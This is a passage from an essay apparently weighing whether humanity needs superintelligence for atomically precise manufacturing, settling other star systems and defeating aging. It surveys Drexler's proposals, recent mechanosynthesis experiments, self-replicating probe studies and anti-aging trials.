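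Enhancement is most valuable if alignment is hard, as Benson-Tilsen believes, and if the world waits decades to build superintelligence. The second condition looks much less likely than the first. In the comments on his survey, someone who had spent a few years researching enhancement before moving to AI alignment wrote that germline engineering could do a lot over several generations, but there wasn't nearly enough time for even one. That would be true if AI companies kept to their present schedules. Relying on enhancement would therefore require something like the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

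Smarter people might also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) believes that enhancement would lower the risk on balance, but he asks for counterarguments and acknowledges that he might persuade himself to stop the work. Enhanced people would choose their own careers, and an AI company could offer them a lot of money. In the example above, if they doubled the pace of AI development without making it any safer, the world would need a stricter ban to get the 66 years.

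## Whether atomically precise manufacturing needs superhuman design

Even with enhanced intelligence and good AI tools, people might find some technologies too hard to design. One candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, which would build products by placing atoms or molecules in exactly specified positions. K. Eric Drexler described it in the 1980s, and nobody has built it yet.

### What Drexler proposed

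In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described technology, from chipping flint to machining aluminum for spaceships, as arranging atoms. He likewise described illness as molecules in our tissues becoming disordered. On this view, better control over atoms would improve both machines and medicine.

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule, push it against a chosen spot on a workpiece and pull back, leaving some of its atoms behind. The push can supply energy that the reaction would otherwise lack, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains. The molecule is also unlikely to react in the wrong place because it touches only the chosen spot.

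The machines could also build more machines. One design in that book has about a billion atoms and arms that each handle a million atoms per second, so it could copy itself in under 15 minutes in a bath of suitable chemicals. After ten hours, or forty doublings, there would be about a trillion copies.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) instead describes a desktop factory in which tiny machines make small parts and larger ones join them together. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, reports his calculations that the factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about three hours) and that production systems could double their total mass in the same time. Starting from one kilogram, thirty doublings would give a million tonnes in three and a half days, given enough energy and raw material.

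Factories like these could make most goods very cheap, because they would run on common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. They might also produce machines small enough to repair aged tissue, or replicators compact enough to send to other stars. The computers Drexler describes in *Nanosystems* would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² digital lives, the largest estimate of the future's population, assumes computers within a factor of four of that efficiency. It requires 10⁴² operations per second around each star, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per watt.

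### Whether it is possible

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley had argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. Much like enzymes, they would position whole molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place.

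Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make a silicon crystal or steel. Without water, he argued, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. A robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want." Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that a designer who got the wrong product could change the molecule, its surroundings or the target. Smalley expected very few reactions to work reliably.

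Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review that the US Congress had requested, found Drexler's ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on spaceflight and to recent studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether Drexler's systems can be built.

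Open Philanthropy found no consensus in 2015 either. The five people it interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was feasible in principle. One of them, the physicist Philip Moriarty, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that soft biological machines could ever lead to Drexler's hard, dry ones, though he could not rule it out. The review relies heavily on Drexler's views, and the person who prepared it had worked with him, so it is probably more favorable to them than most chemists would be.

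Superintelligence is necessary for Drexler's factories only if they are physically possible but beyond human designers. If physics rules them out, a superintelligence could not build them either. If people can design them, a superintelligence would only bring them sooner. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the factories are possible, and a 20% chance that humans would then never manage to build them, the chance that they require superintelligence is 10%.

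### Finding the reactions

Building such a factory would mainly require finding reactions that place atoms reliably, predicting how new reactions will behave, building tools to carry them out, and assembling a system of billions of parts. Researchers have recently made the most progress on the reactions.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, does this with an altered scanning tunneling microscope. Such a microscope normally scans a surface with a sharp metal tip whose exact shape nobody knows. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the reverse arrangement. The researchers scattered tall, rigid molecules on a silicon surface and moved a broad, flat silicon probe over them. Each molecule produces an image of the probe and can then react with it, so the molecules are the tools and the probe is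 the workpiece. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed the one hydrogen atom the researchers had chosen.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same method to add atoms. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed it from two spots, and pressed a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms against them. The pair attached as intended in 184 of 197 attempts. They arranged nine pairs in an X and joined two pairs into a chain of four carbon atoms.

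These reactions took place in a vacuum, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with no voltage applied. A simple push produced the intended result 93% of the time, which is good evidence against Smalley's claim that it would usually fail. He was closer to the truth about the short list of reactions, since CBN's three papers cover only the removal of hydrogen, the removal of silicon and the addition of carbon pairs. All three are preprints, and the company hopes to sell the technology.

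People also corrected reactions that went wrong. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers replaced a germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, which forms a stronger bond, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. The idea behind the change was simple, so the limit at this stage seems to be how quickly chemists can make and test new tools. The data are not public because the company treats them as intellectual property.

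### Predicting them

Modeling is a harder case. As the tool pulls away, the bond between germanium and carbon has to break while the bond between silicon and carbon holds. Using small model molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond. The two are almost equal, and if anything the silicon bond is weaker and would break first. In the experiments, the germanium bond broke almost every time, and a fuller simulation of the tool's whole movement agreed with this result.

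Greater intelligence would probably help most at this stage. A mind that could predict any reaction accurately might skip thousands of failed tests and choose tools that no chemist would think to try. But narrow AI could also learn to predict reactions, as AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures. Chemists can also still run experiments when they can't calculate the answer.

### Building the tools

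CBN's method is extremely slow. Each molecule can supply its carbon only once, so the operator has to keep moving to fresh ones, and the probe advances in tiny steps with a new image after each. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a microscope that placed two atoms a minute would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ years to assemble it, billions of times the age of the universe. Even at the million operations per second that Drexler calculated for each device, finishing in three hours would take 2.5 quadrillion devices. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so his scheme depends on machines that make more machines.

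Funding has limited this stage more than any other. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the technology receives relatively little investment. In 2015, the US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy found no focused program for atomically precise manufacturing. Richard Jones thought about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field.

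Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility was stalling progress, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) suggests another reason, that the literature's emphasis on speculative scenarios draws researchers away from achievable goals. CBN got its results with a large team that a banknote printer and the Canadian government paid to pursue the goal directly, which suggests that Drexler was at least partly right. Those results are only weak evidence of how hard the remaining stages will be. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* reports a common criticism that there has been very little experimental progress since 1992.

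### Assembling a whole system

Small error rates become serious when a product has many parts. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a sequence of nine steps succeeds about half the time, and a sequence of a hundred about once in a thousand. A billion-atom machine built two atoms at a time takes 500 million steps. Even if only one step in a billion went wrong, about four in ten machines would contain a mistake. The 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

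The National Research Council made the same point about self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid arrange themselves. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so past some level of complexity almost every product would be faulty. Manufacturers sort and purify their parts before using them. In early work on error correction in CBN, Blue and colleagues could pick up stray silicon atoms with the same tool that had left them there. Drexler also planned for redundant parts, so that a machine could work with some of them missing.

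Complexity alone probably isn't the obstacle, because engineers already design chips with tens of billions of transistors by combining standard parts and checking the result with software. Drexler's factory would have a similar structure. But the chip industry took decades to reach that scale and sold useful products all along. A company that can only place a few atoms at a time has much less to sell, though it might find early customers in quantum computing, which CBN's researchers mention as a use for their structures.

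Biological molecules offer another route that avoids the problem of speed, because trillions of them can assemble at once in a test tube. Drexler would begin with machines made of proteins or DNA, use them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then build harder and more precise machines. He described to Open Philanthropy a printer that would work in liquid, with a light-controlled head that moved about a nanometer at a time. The printer would be too floppy to place individual small molecules.

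Some of the parts for such a machine are already within reach. Researchers can fold long strands of DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, a narrow AI program that generates the shapes of new proteins, and other software then chooses amino acids that should fold into them. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. These results are good evidence that people with narrow AI can design molecular parts that evolution never produced, but weaker evidence that they can design a whole factory, because a protein that binds to a target is much simpler than a machine that moves, detects its errors and copies itself.

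CBN can put atoms where it wants, but not in bulk. Biochemists can make molecular structures in bulk but cannot yet use them to place atoms freely. Nobody has shown how to combine the two abilities. Combining them may require an idea no human would have, but there is no sign of that yet, and people have solved the problems they have met so far with ordinary chemistry.

### Whether a great future needs it

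Living cells already do much of what Drexler wanted. A bacterium contains about a hundred billion atoms, roughly a hundred times as many as the replicator in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and can copy itself in about twenty minutes in a rich broth. Proofreading and repair enzymes keep its copying errors to at most about one per billion letters of DNA. So machines with molecular precision can build more of themselves, and humanity can use them by learning to redesign cells.

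Smalley was right that cells can't make steel or silicon chips, but ordinary factories can. Together, redesigned cells and better factories could supply most of what people want from atomically precise manufacturing, including food, medicines, materials and machines. A self-replicating probe could carry conventional mining and manufacturing equipment, although this would probably make it much heavier. Medicine already uses molecular machines such as enzymes and antibodies, which act on individual molecules.

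A civilization without superintelligence might even be safer if it didn't have Drexler's factories. Open Philanthropy thought the factories would make it easier, perhaps even for small groups, to develop new weapons and produce them quickly in large numbers. Drexler suggested designing factories that can make only a limited range of products, but somebody would have to stop people from building unrestricted ones.

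The loss would be largest if every digital life counts equally. If computers made without atomic precision were a thousand times less efficient than Bostrom assumed, a star could support only a thousandth as many digital minds, and 99.9% of the value would be lost. If value instead grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, the loss is about 6%, because the logarithm falls from 52 to 49. Even if every life counts equally, humanity needs efficient computers, which the chip industry may find a way to make without mechanosynthesis.

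## Settling other star systems without superintelligence

To fill their galaxy, the settlers would have needed spacecraft that could cross light-years, stop, and build an industry out of whatever rock they found. If nobody can make Drexler's molecular factories, each spacecraft would have to carry ordinary machinery, which might weigh hundreds of tonnes. It would also have to work alone, because a question sent home from even the nearest star would not be answered for more than eight years. This isolation is the main reason to think settlement needs superintelligence, but some stages of the mission need hardly any intelligence on board, and others need about as much as a good engineer has.

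### Launch, cruise and braking

The Voyager 1 spacecraft travels at about 17 kilometers per second. At that speed, covering the distance to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years. At 1% of the speed of light, it would take about 420 years.

Rockets are a poor way to reach such speeds because they have to carry their fuel. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketches a fusion-powered craft that would coast at 12% of light speed for 43 years to Barnard's star, six light-years away. It would weigh about 10.7 million tonnes at launch, of which only about 1,000 would be payload. Most of the rest would be fuel from Jupiter's atmosphere, and nobody has yet built a fusion rocket.

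*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching the craft from a fixed launcher, such as a coilgun, so that it doesn't have to carry a launch engine. A coilgun pulls an object along a line of magnets. One that accelerated a craft at a thousand times Earth's gravity would have to be about 460,000 kilometers long to bring it to 1% of light speed. That is more than the distance to the Moon, though the magnets could float separately in space. Energy is less of a problem, since the kinetic energy of a 500-tonne craft at that speed is less than 1% of the energy the world uses in a year. The launch needs no intelligence on board, and engineers at home can test and repair the launcher.

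The craft then has to keep working for centuries. In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Over the next five months, engineers traced the fault to a failed memory chip and moved the affected software elsewhere. Each exchange of messages took almost two days. With a craft near Barnard's star, each would take twelve years, so a repair that needed ten exchanges would take more than a century. The craft would have to diagnose its own faults, which is difficult, but human engineers already do this.

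It would also need spare parts. Freitas borrowed an estimate from Project Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed starship, which allowed 20 tonnes of workshops and spares for a 450-tonne payload over 50 years. At that rate, a 420-year flight would need spares weighing about 37% as much as the payload.

Slow flight makes dust much less dangerous. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would deliver that much energy. At 1%, the grain would have to weigh about 0.2 milligrams, roughly 120,000 times as much.

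Braking is also easier at lower speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram payload from 50% of light speed with a fission rocket would take 31 tonnes of rocket and fuel. With the same formula and very efficient engine, a 500-tonne craft traveling at 1% of light speed would need only about 145 tonnes. Spacecraft can already land without human control. When the Perseverance rover reached Mars in 2021, its software had to handle the whole descent because its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth.

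### Mining and self-copying

In Freitas's design, a 443-tonne "seed" lands on a small moon of a giant planet. Its robots take 500 years to build a 346,000-tonne factory, which takes another 500 years to build one new starship. Without the factory, the seed's machines would take 390,000 years to build the ship.

The factory would have to process about 100,000 tonnes of ore for every tonne of starship, not counting fuel, because the design uses molybdenum and other metals that are scarce in the rock. Freitas thought that using more common elements could cut the probe's mass or its copying time at least tenfold. People could choose those elements before launch, but the machines on the moon would still have to find ore in a place nobody had explored, as human geologists do on Earth. Engineers have hardly begun work on this stage. An instrument on the Perseverance rover made about 122 grams of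 oxygen from Martian air, but nobody has yet refined metal on another world.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine can be copied without great intelligence. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a description of the machine itself, which he imagined on a tape. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, explains how the machine copies itself "without really understanding what it is doing". The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches the new machine on.

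Some people had thought self-copying was impossible because a complete description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine first follow the instructions on the tape and then copy the tape without interpreting it, so the tape only has to describe the rest of the machine. Living cells do the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy separately when they divide. Von Neumann also proved that self-copying was possible in a mathematical model, a grid of squares that each had 29 possible states. The machine took up 32,000 squares and its coded description another 150,000.

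However, his machine finds its parts ready-made, and the hard part of self-copying is making them from rock. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of starting with ready-made parts, a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

### Parts a machine cannot make

A factory has full "closure" if it can make every part of itself. The *Feasibility* section of the NASA study describes a hypothetical 100-tonne factory on the Moon that could make 100 tonnes of its own parts each year. After a year of setting up and ten yearly doublings, there would be about a thousand factories. The study estimates that a full description of the first one would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap phone.

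A self-copying factory is hard to design because the machines that make its parts are themselves made of parts, which need machines to make them. Suppose that making each kind of part requires, on average, m new kinds. A factory that starts with N kinds then needs N/(1 − m) in total. If m is 0.5, the total is twice N, and if m is 0.9, it is ten times N. If m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit and the factory can never copy itself. So designers need machines that can each make many different parts.

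Earlier studies of space factories had estimated closure at 90 to 96%. The missing items, called "vitamin parts", include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. This would be a nuisance on the Moon, where Earth could send 4 to 10 tonnes of parts for each new factory, but a much bigger problem in another star system. To grow from 100 to 100,000 tonnes at 96% closure, a factory would need about 4,000 tonnes of vitamin parts, forty times its starting mass. A probe could bring enough chips for a few copies, but its descendants would have to share that stock, and replication would stop when it ran out.

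Robots have built robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open a plant where robots would build robots, with only about 100 supervisors. Factories like that still buy their chips, steel and bearings from other companies.

Chips are the hardest parts to make. Freitas estimated that machines able to make all of his factory's electronics on time would weigh about 700 tonnes, more than the whole seed. He planned for a much smaller set of machines, half of which would spend 267 years copying themselves before starting on electronics. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked on 3D-printing electric motors from materials available on the Moon and on replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which are much easier to make. He is optimistic, and titled a 2022 paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. But at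 two tubes per bit, the memory for NASA's factory would take more than 500 billion tubes, so designers would have to store most of the information some other way, perhaps on magnetic tape.

A more intelligent probe needs better chips, which make it harder for the probe to copy itself. If superintelligence needs the most advanced chips, a superintelligent probe might be the hardest kind to copy. People who wanted to settle the galaxy without superintelligence could use simple probes with crude computers, as long as those computers could handle whatever the probes found.

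Human-level intelligence can run an industry that makes all its own parts, as the world economy already does. The open problem is shrinking that economy to a few hundred tonnes and doing without most of its workers. A superintelligence would probably find a compact design sooner, but human engineers could work on the problem for centuries and test each design on the Moon, where a failure would do little harm.

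### Delivering people

Biological humans could send a generation ship, on which people live, have children and die during the trip. At 1% of light speed, reaching the nearest star would take about 17 generations. A 10,000-tonne ship moving that fast would have kinetic energy equal to about 7% of the energy the world uses in a year. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, a database and a factory is a self-replicating probe, though they consider it impractical.

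A generation ship needs no AI more capable than a human, because its crew of a few thousand people could deal with problems as they arose. The engineers in the NASA study noted that people could also live in a factory and help it build copies of itself.

Nobody has shown that people could survive a 400-year trip to another star. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed set of greenhouses in Arizona, and the oxygen level fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. No one has stayed in space for a year and a half at a stretch, or conceived or given birth there. Radiation would damage travelers' cells throughout the trip unless the ship had heavy shielding. The crew would also need a government that stayed peaceful the whole way, and the people born on board would never have agreed to go.

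Most of these problems are much easier to solve near Earth. People could live for centuries in rotating habitats around the Sun, with help close by, before anyone left for another star. By then, settlers might not need a planet with breathable air, because they could build more habitats from asteroids. If people had also learned to prevent aging, those who set out could live long enough to arrive.

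A ship could carry frozen embryos, which weigh almost nothing. In 2025, a baby was born from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years, but a slow ship would have to keep embryos frozen for hundreds of years. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but nobody has grown a human being from embryo to birth outside a body. Somebody would also have to raise the children, which probably takes human-level ability, and leaving them to a machine with only narrow skills would be cruel.

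Emulated human minds would be the easiest to send, if researchers succeed in making them. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of one brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. They calculate that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as bits, could hold about as many records as Britain has people. DNA could store about a fiftieth as much, or records of more than a million people per gram. Once a factory at the destination had built computers, emulated people could also travel as signals, at the speed of light. Transmitting one person would take about 25 years at a million bits per second, a rate far beyond present technology over such distances.

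Emulations could also provide the intelligence needed on board. A few hundred emulated engineers could repair the ship, look for ore and raise children, and they would not need to be any smarter than the people they were based on.

### How long it would take

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a craft traveling at 1% of light speed would need about 10 million years to cross it without stopping. If settlers instead moved ten light-years at a time, and each new settlement took 1,000 years to send out the next ship, as in Freitas's design, the 10,000 stops would add another 10 million years. If each settlement took 10,000 years, the crossing would take 110 million years.

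The Sun will shine for about another five billion years and the smallest stars for trillions, so even 110 million years is a small part of the time available. Copying would hardly limit the pace, because 37 doublings would turn one settlement into over 100 billion. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) found self-copying probes superior for exploring more than 1,000 stars beyond about 100 light-years, so a civilization could start by sending ordinary probes to nearby stars.

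Probes can reach only some other galaxies, because space expands while they travel. Armstrong and Sandberg examine what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every bright galaxy still within reach. Their plan is to take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into mirrors around the Sun. One square kilometer of solar panels would power the first mining, and each batch of mirrors would power the mining for the next. Dismantling the planet would take 31 years, and the mirrors would then power the launchers.

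| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket used for braking | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch everything, 30-gram replicators | Time to launch everything, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times were calculated by assuming that the mirrors catch all the Sun's light, turn a third of it into useful power and use it for nothing else. Armstrong and Sandberg would send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where dust would destroy most of them. They say that if there were ten times as much large dust, it would be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies.

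The 30-gram replicator is a guess based on nature. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg allow 30 grams for something that could do the same on an asteroid, including its AI, but they offer no design for it. The 500-tonne replicator is closer to ordinary engineering, but stopping one from 50% of light speed would take almost 600 million tonnes of rocket, nearly all of it uranium. A full set of such probes would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Mercury contains. Fusion fuel is far more plentiful, since the giant planets hold vast amounts of deuterium.

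The calculation assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Armstrong and Sandberg think self-replicators and AI are plausible within a few thousand years, perhaps as programmed cells or altered animal brains. Neither assumption explicitly includes superintelligence, but full automation would cover everything a skilled human does, so it implies at least human-level general AI. If humans could never automate this much by themselves, the low energy requirement would not help.

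Slow ships would seriously limit settlement outside the galaxy. By the same equations, a craft launched at 1% of light speed could reach only about 700 bright galaxies on a single flight, because the expansion of space would carry the rest out of reach. Stopping to relaunch would extend its range, but not to nearly 116 million galaxies. A civilization limited to slow ships could fill the Milky Way and still lose nearly all the value that depends on scale.

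### Whether the machines would have to be superintelligent

The EA Forum essay on stagnation bases its case for AI in space on the need for autonomous, intelligent agents. A ship's crew or a group of emulations would meet that need. Other stars are light-years away, so a ship would need good judgment on board, but that doesn't show that human judgment would be too weak.

Unforeseen failures are a better reason to want superintelligence. An unexpected dust cloud or an unknown kind of rock might ruin a plan that took centuries to make, and a superintelligence might find a solution that no crew would. AI agents have so far been poor at open-ended problems of this kind, as their rejected research papers showed.

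One way to offset a low chance of success is to send more ships. If each had only a 10% chance, 44 of them would give a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. But this works only if the ships fail for different reasons, since a shared design flaw could make all 44 fail.

The other reply is to learn from failure. A craft sent to the nearest star at 1% of light speed would take about 420 years to arrive, and its report would take another four to come back. Ten attempts, each improved after the last, would take about 4,300 years. At a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1%, humanity would have about a 1.4% chance of surviving that long. At 0.001%, the chance would be 96%. A superintelligence that succeeded on the first attempt would therefore be very valuable at the higher risk but only slightly useful at the lower one. People could also avoid many of the failures by practicing in the outer Solar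 System, where an answer from Earth takes hours. Freitas suggested letting the first probe copy itself in our Solar System before sending one to another star, although the test would take about a thousand years.

Governing other star systems would also be hard because messages can't travel faster than light. Settlements on opposite sides of the galaxy would wait 200,000 years for a reply, so no central authority could rule them. A superintelligence would face the same limit, but it could put identical copies of itself in every system. If the copies' aims never changed, they could act together without communicating.

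Human settlements would grow different from one another. Armstrong and Sandberg think they would differ less if the first civilization sent probes directly to distant targets, because only about two rounds of settlement would then separate it from its farthest descendants. Freitas worried less about evolution among the probes. He expected that, at the mutation rates found in living things, significant change would take about a million generations, or a billion years, long after the probes had explored the whole galaxy. His estimate applies to random copying errors, and people change their customs much faster.

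The settlers may not need a common government. If each settlement lives well by its own standards, a galaxy of many cultures could be as good as a uniform one, or better. Cultural drift would be a serious loss if some settlements became cruel or tried to destroy others. Copies of a superintelligence could prevent that by holding every settlement to the founders' values, but they would also preserve any mistakes in those values for billions of years.

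## Defeating aging without superintelligence

People who aged as we do would die before the end of a 420-year flight to another star. The settlers' lives of thousands of years are also among the best things about their galaxy. The heads of AI companies often promise cures for disease as a reward for building superintelligence. If people cannot defeat aging without it, everyone now alive has a strong personal reason to want it soon.

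### What defeating aging means

In 1825, the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adults' death rates rise exponentially with age. In rich countries today, the yearly death rate doubles about every eight years from about age 30, so a 70-year-old is roughly 32 times as likely to die within a year as a 30-year-old:

death rate at age x = m × 2^((x − 30)/8)

Here m is the annual death rate at age 30. If m is 0.074%, people who reach 30 die at 79 on average, close to the actual figure for the United States.

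Curing a disease lowers the death rate but does not stop it from doubling with every eight years of age. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If it causes the same share at every age, eliminating it would give everyone the death rate of someone 2.6 years younger, because 8 × log₂(1/0.8) is 2.6. Demographers' more detailed estimates of the gain are around three years. The gain is small because old people who avoid cancer soon die of something else.

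| Change from age 30 onward | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Cancer eliminated | 81 |
| Death rates halved at every age | 87 |
| Death rates cut by 99% at every age | 131 |
| Aging slowed by half (death rate doubles every 16 years) | 112 |
| Aging slowed by 90% (every 80 years) | 277 |
| Aging stopped | about 1,380 |

Defeating aging means stopping the rise in death rates with age, as in the last row. To help people who are already old, it also has to include rejuvenation. Without it, someone whose aging stopped at 60, when the death rate is about 1% a year, would live only about another hundred years on average.

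S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues concluded in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century unless treatments can markedly slow aging itself. They studied Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will ever reach 100. Large gains are hard to achieve because each additional eight years of life expectancy requires halving all death rates again. The study is good evidence that curing diseases one at a time will not produce very long lives. It provides little evidence about what a treatment for aging could do, because none existed during those years.

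### Treatments in human trials

The most ambitious human-led approach tries to make old cells young again. In 2006, the scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic cell. A cell that fully returns to that state no longer does its old job and may form a tumor. In partial reprogramming, scientists switch on some of these genes for a limited time, hoping to get a younger cell of the same kind.

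In June 2026, the Boston company Life Biosciences (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a trial of this idea. Its therapy, ER-100, is for glaucoma and another disease that damages the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. A virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into the eye in a single injection, and the genes work only while the patient takes a common antibiotic. The company left out the fourth gene, which can cause cancer. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) explains that researchers chose the eye because it is relatively isolated from the rest of the body, which makes side effects easier to monitor.

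Life Biosciences reported on the first three patients in October. None had a serious side effect in 56 days. In two of them, sensitivity to light improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points tested in their field of vision. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) describes these results as early signs of improved vision. But the trial has no comparison group, and people often do better on this test because they have practiced it. The results are better evidence that a low dose is safe in the short term than that it works. The trial's safety board has recommended tripling the dose.

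Even complete success would rejuvenate only one kind of cell in one organ. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who co-founded the company, believes that aging comes largely from cells losing the information that controls which genes they use. If he is right, similar treatments might work throughout the body. The company is developing some for other organs. But old bodies also accumulate mutations and stiffened tissue, and resetting which genes cells use might not repair either.

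Drugs that slow aging are further along but have less potential. In 2009, a US government program found that rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, lengthened the lives of male mice by 9% and female mice by 14%. The mice started taking it when they were roughly as old as a 60-year-old person. In 2025, researchers in Germany reported that combining rapamycin with a cancer drug lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. In a human trial lasting nearly a year, low doses of rapamycin were fairly safe but did not reduce deep abdominal fat, the trial's main measure. A proposed trial would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether it delays several diseases at once. Its organizers have spent years looking for money, partly because the drug's patent expired long ago and no company stands to profit.

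Researchers have begun using narrow AI to design drugs for the diseases of old age. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so larger trials will have to confirm the result.

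### How long a trial would take

Suppose 10,000 people aged 60 join a trial, and half of them take a drug that halves the speed of aging. By Gompertz's formula, about 300 of the untreated people and 270 of the treated people would die within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten years, the figures would be about 730 and 590, which would be convincing. A stronger treatment could be tested much faster. If it gave 60-year-olds the death rate of 44-year-olds, about 52 untreated people and 13 treated people would die in the first year.

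A superintelligence would have to wait ten years for the weaker drug too, unless it found an early sign that reliably predicted how long people would live. Scientists already estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, but nobody has shown that treatments that lower the estimate also lengthen life. If trials take up ten of the fifteen years needed to develop a drug, doing everything else instantly would cut the total time by only a third.

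### Whether intelligence is what medicine lacks

In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky argues that the main limits on medical progress are data, regulation and incentives. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence and criticizes the AI companies' plans. She supports narrow AI in medicine, including programs that design drugs or predict whether they will be toxic.

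Medical data are scarce and often wrong. According to Javorsky, 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people, and up to 70% of biomedical findings do not hold up when other scientists repeat the work. An AI trained on the published literature would learn the mistakes too. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she argues that cancer researchers have nothing like the database of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Scientists know even less about what health looks like, because clinics mostly collect data on people who are already sick. She praises the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years.

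Incentives and regulation can keep a good drug from patients. In 2020, researchers validated halicin, an antibiotic that AI had helped them find, but patients still cannot get it. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly to prevent resistance, so companies earn little from them. Javorsky objects that American drug rules date from 1962 and assume that each drug treats one disease and should be judged by its average effect. A drug that works very well for 30% of patients may therefore fail. The rules are especially unsuited to treatments for aging, because regulators approve drugs for diseases and do not count aging as one.

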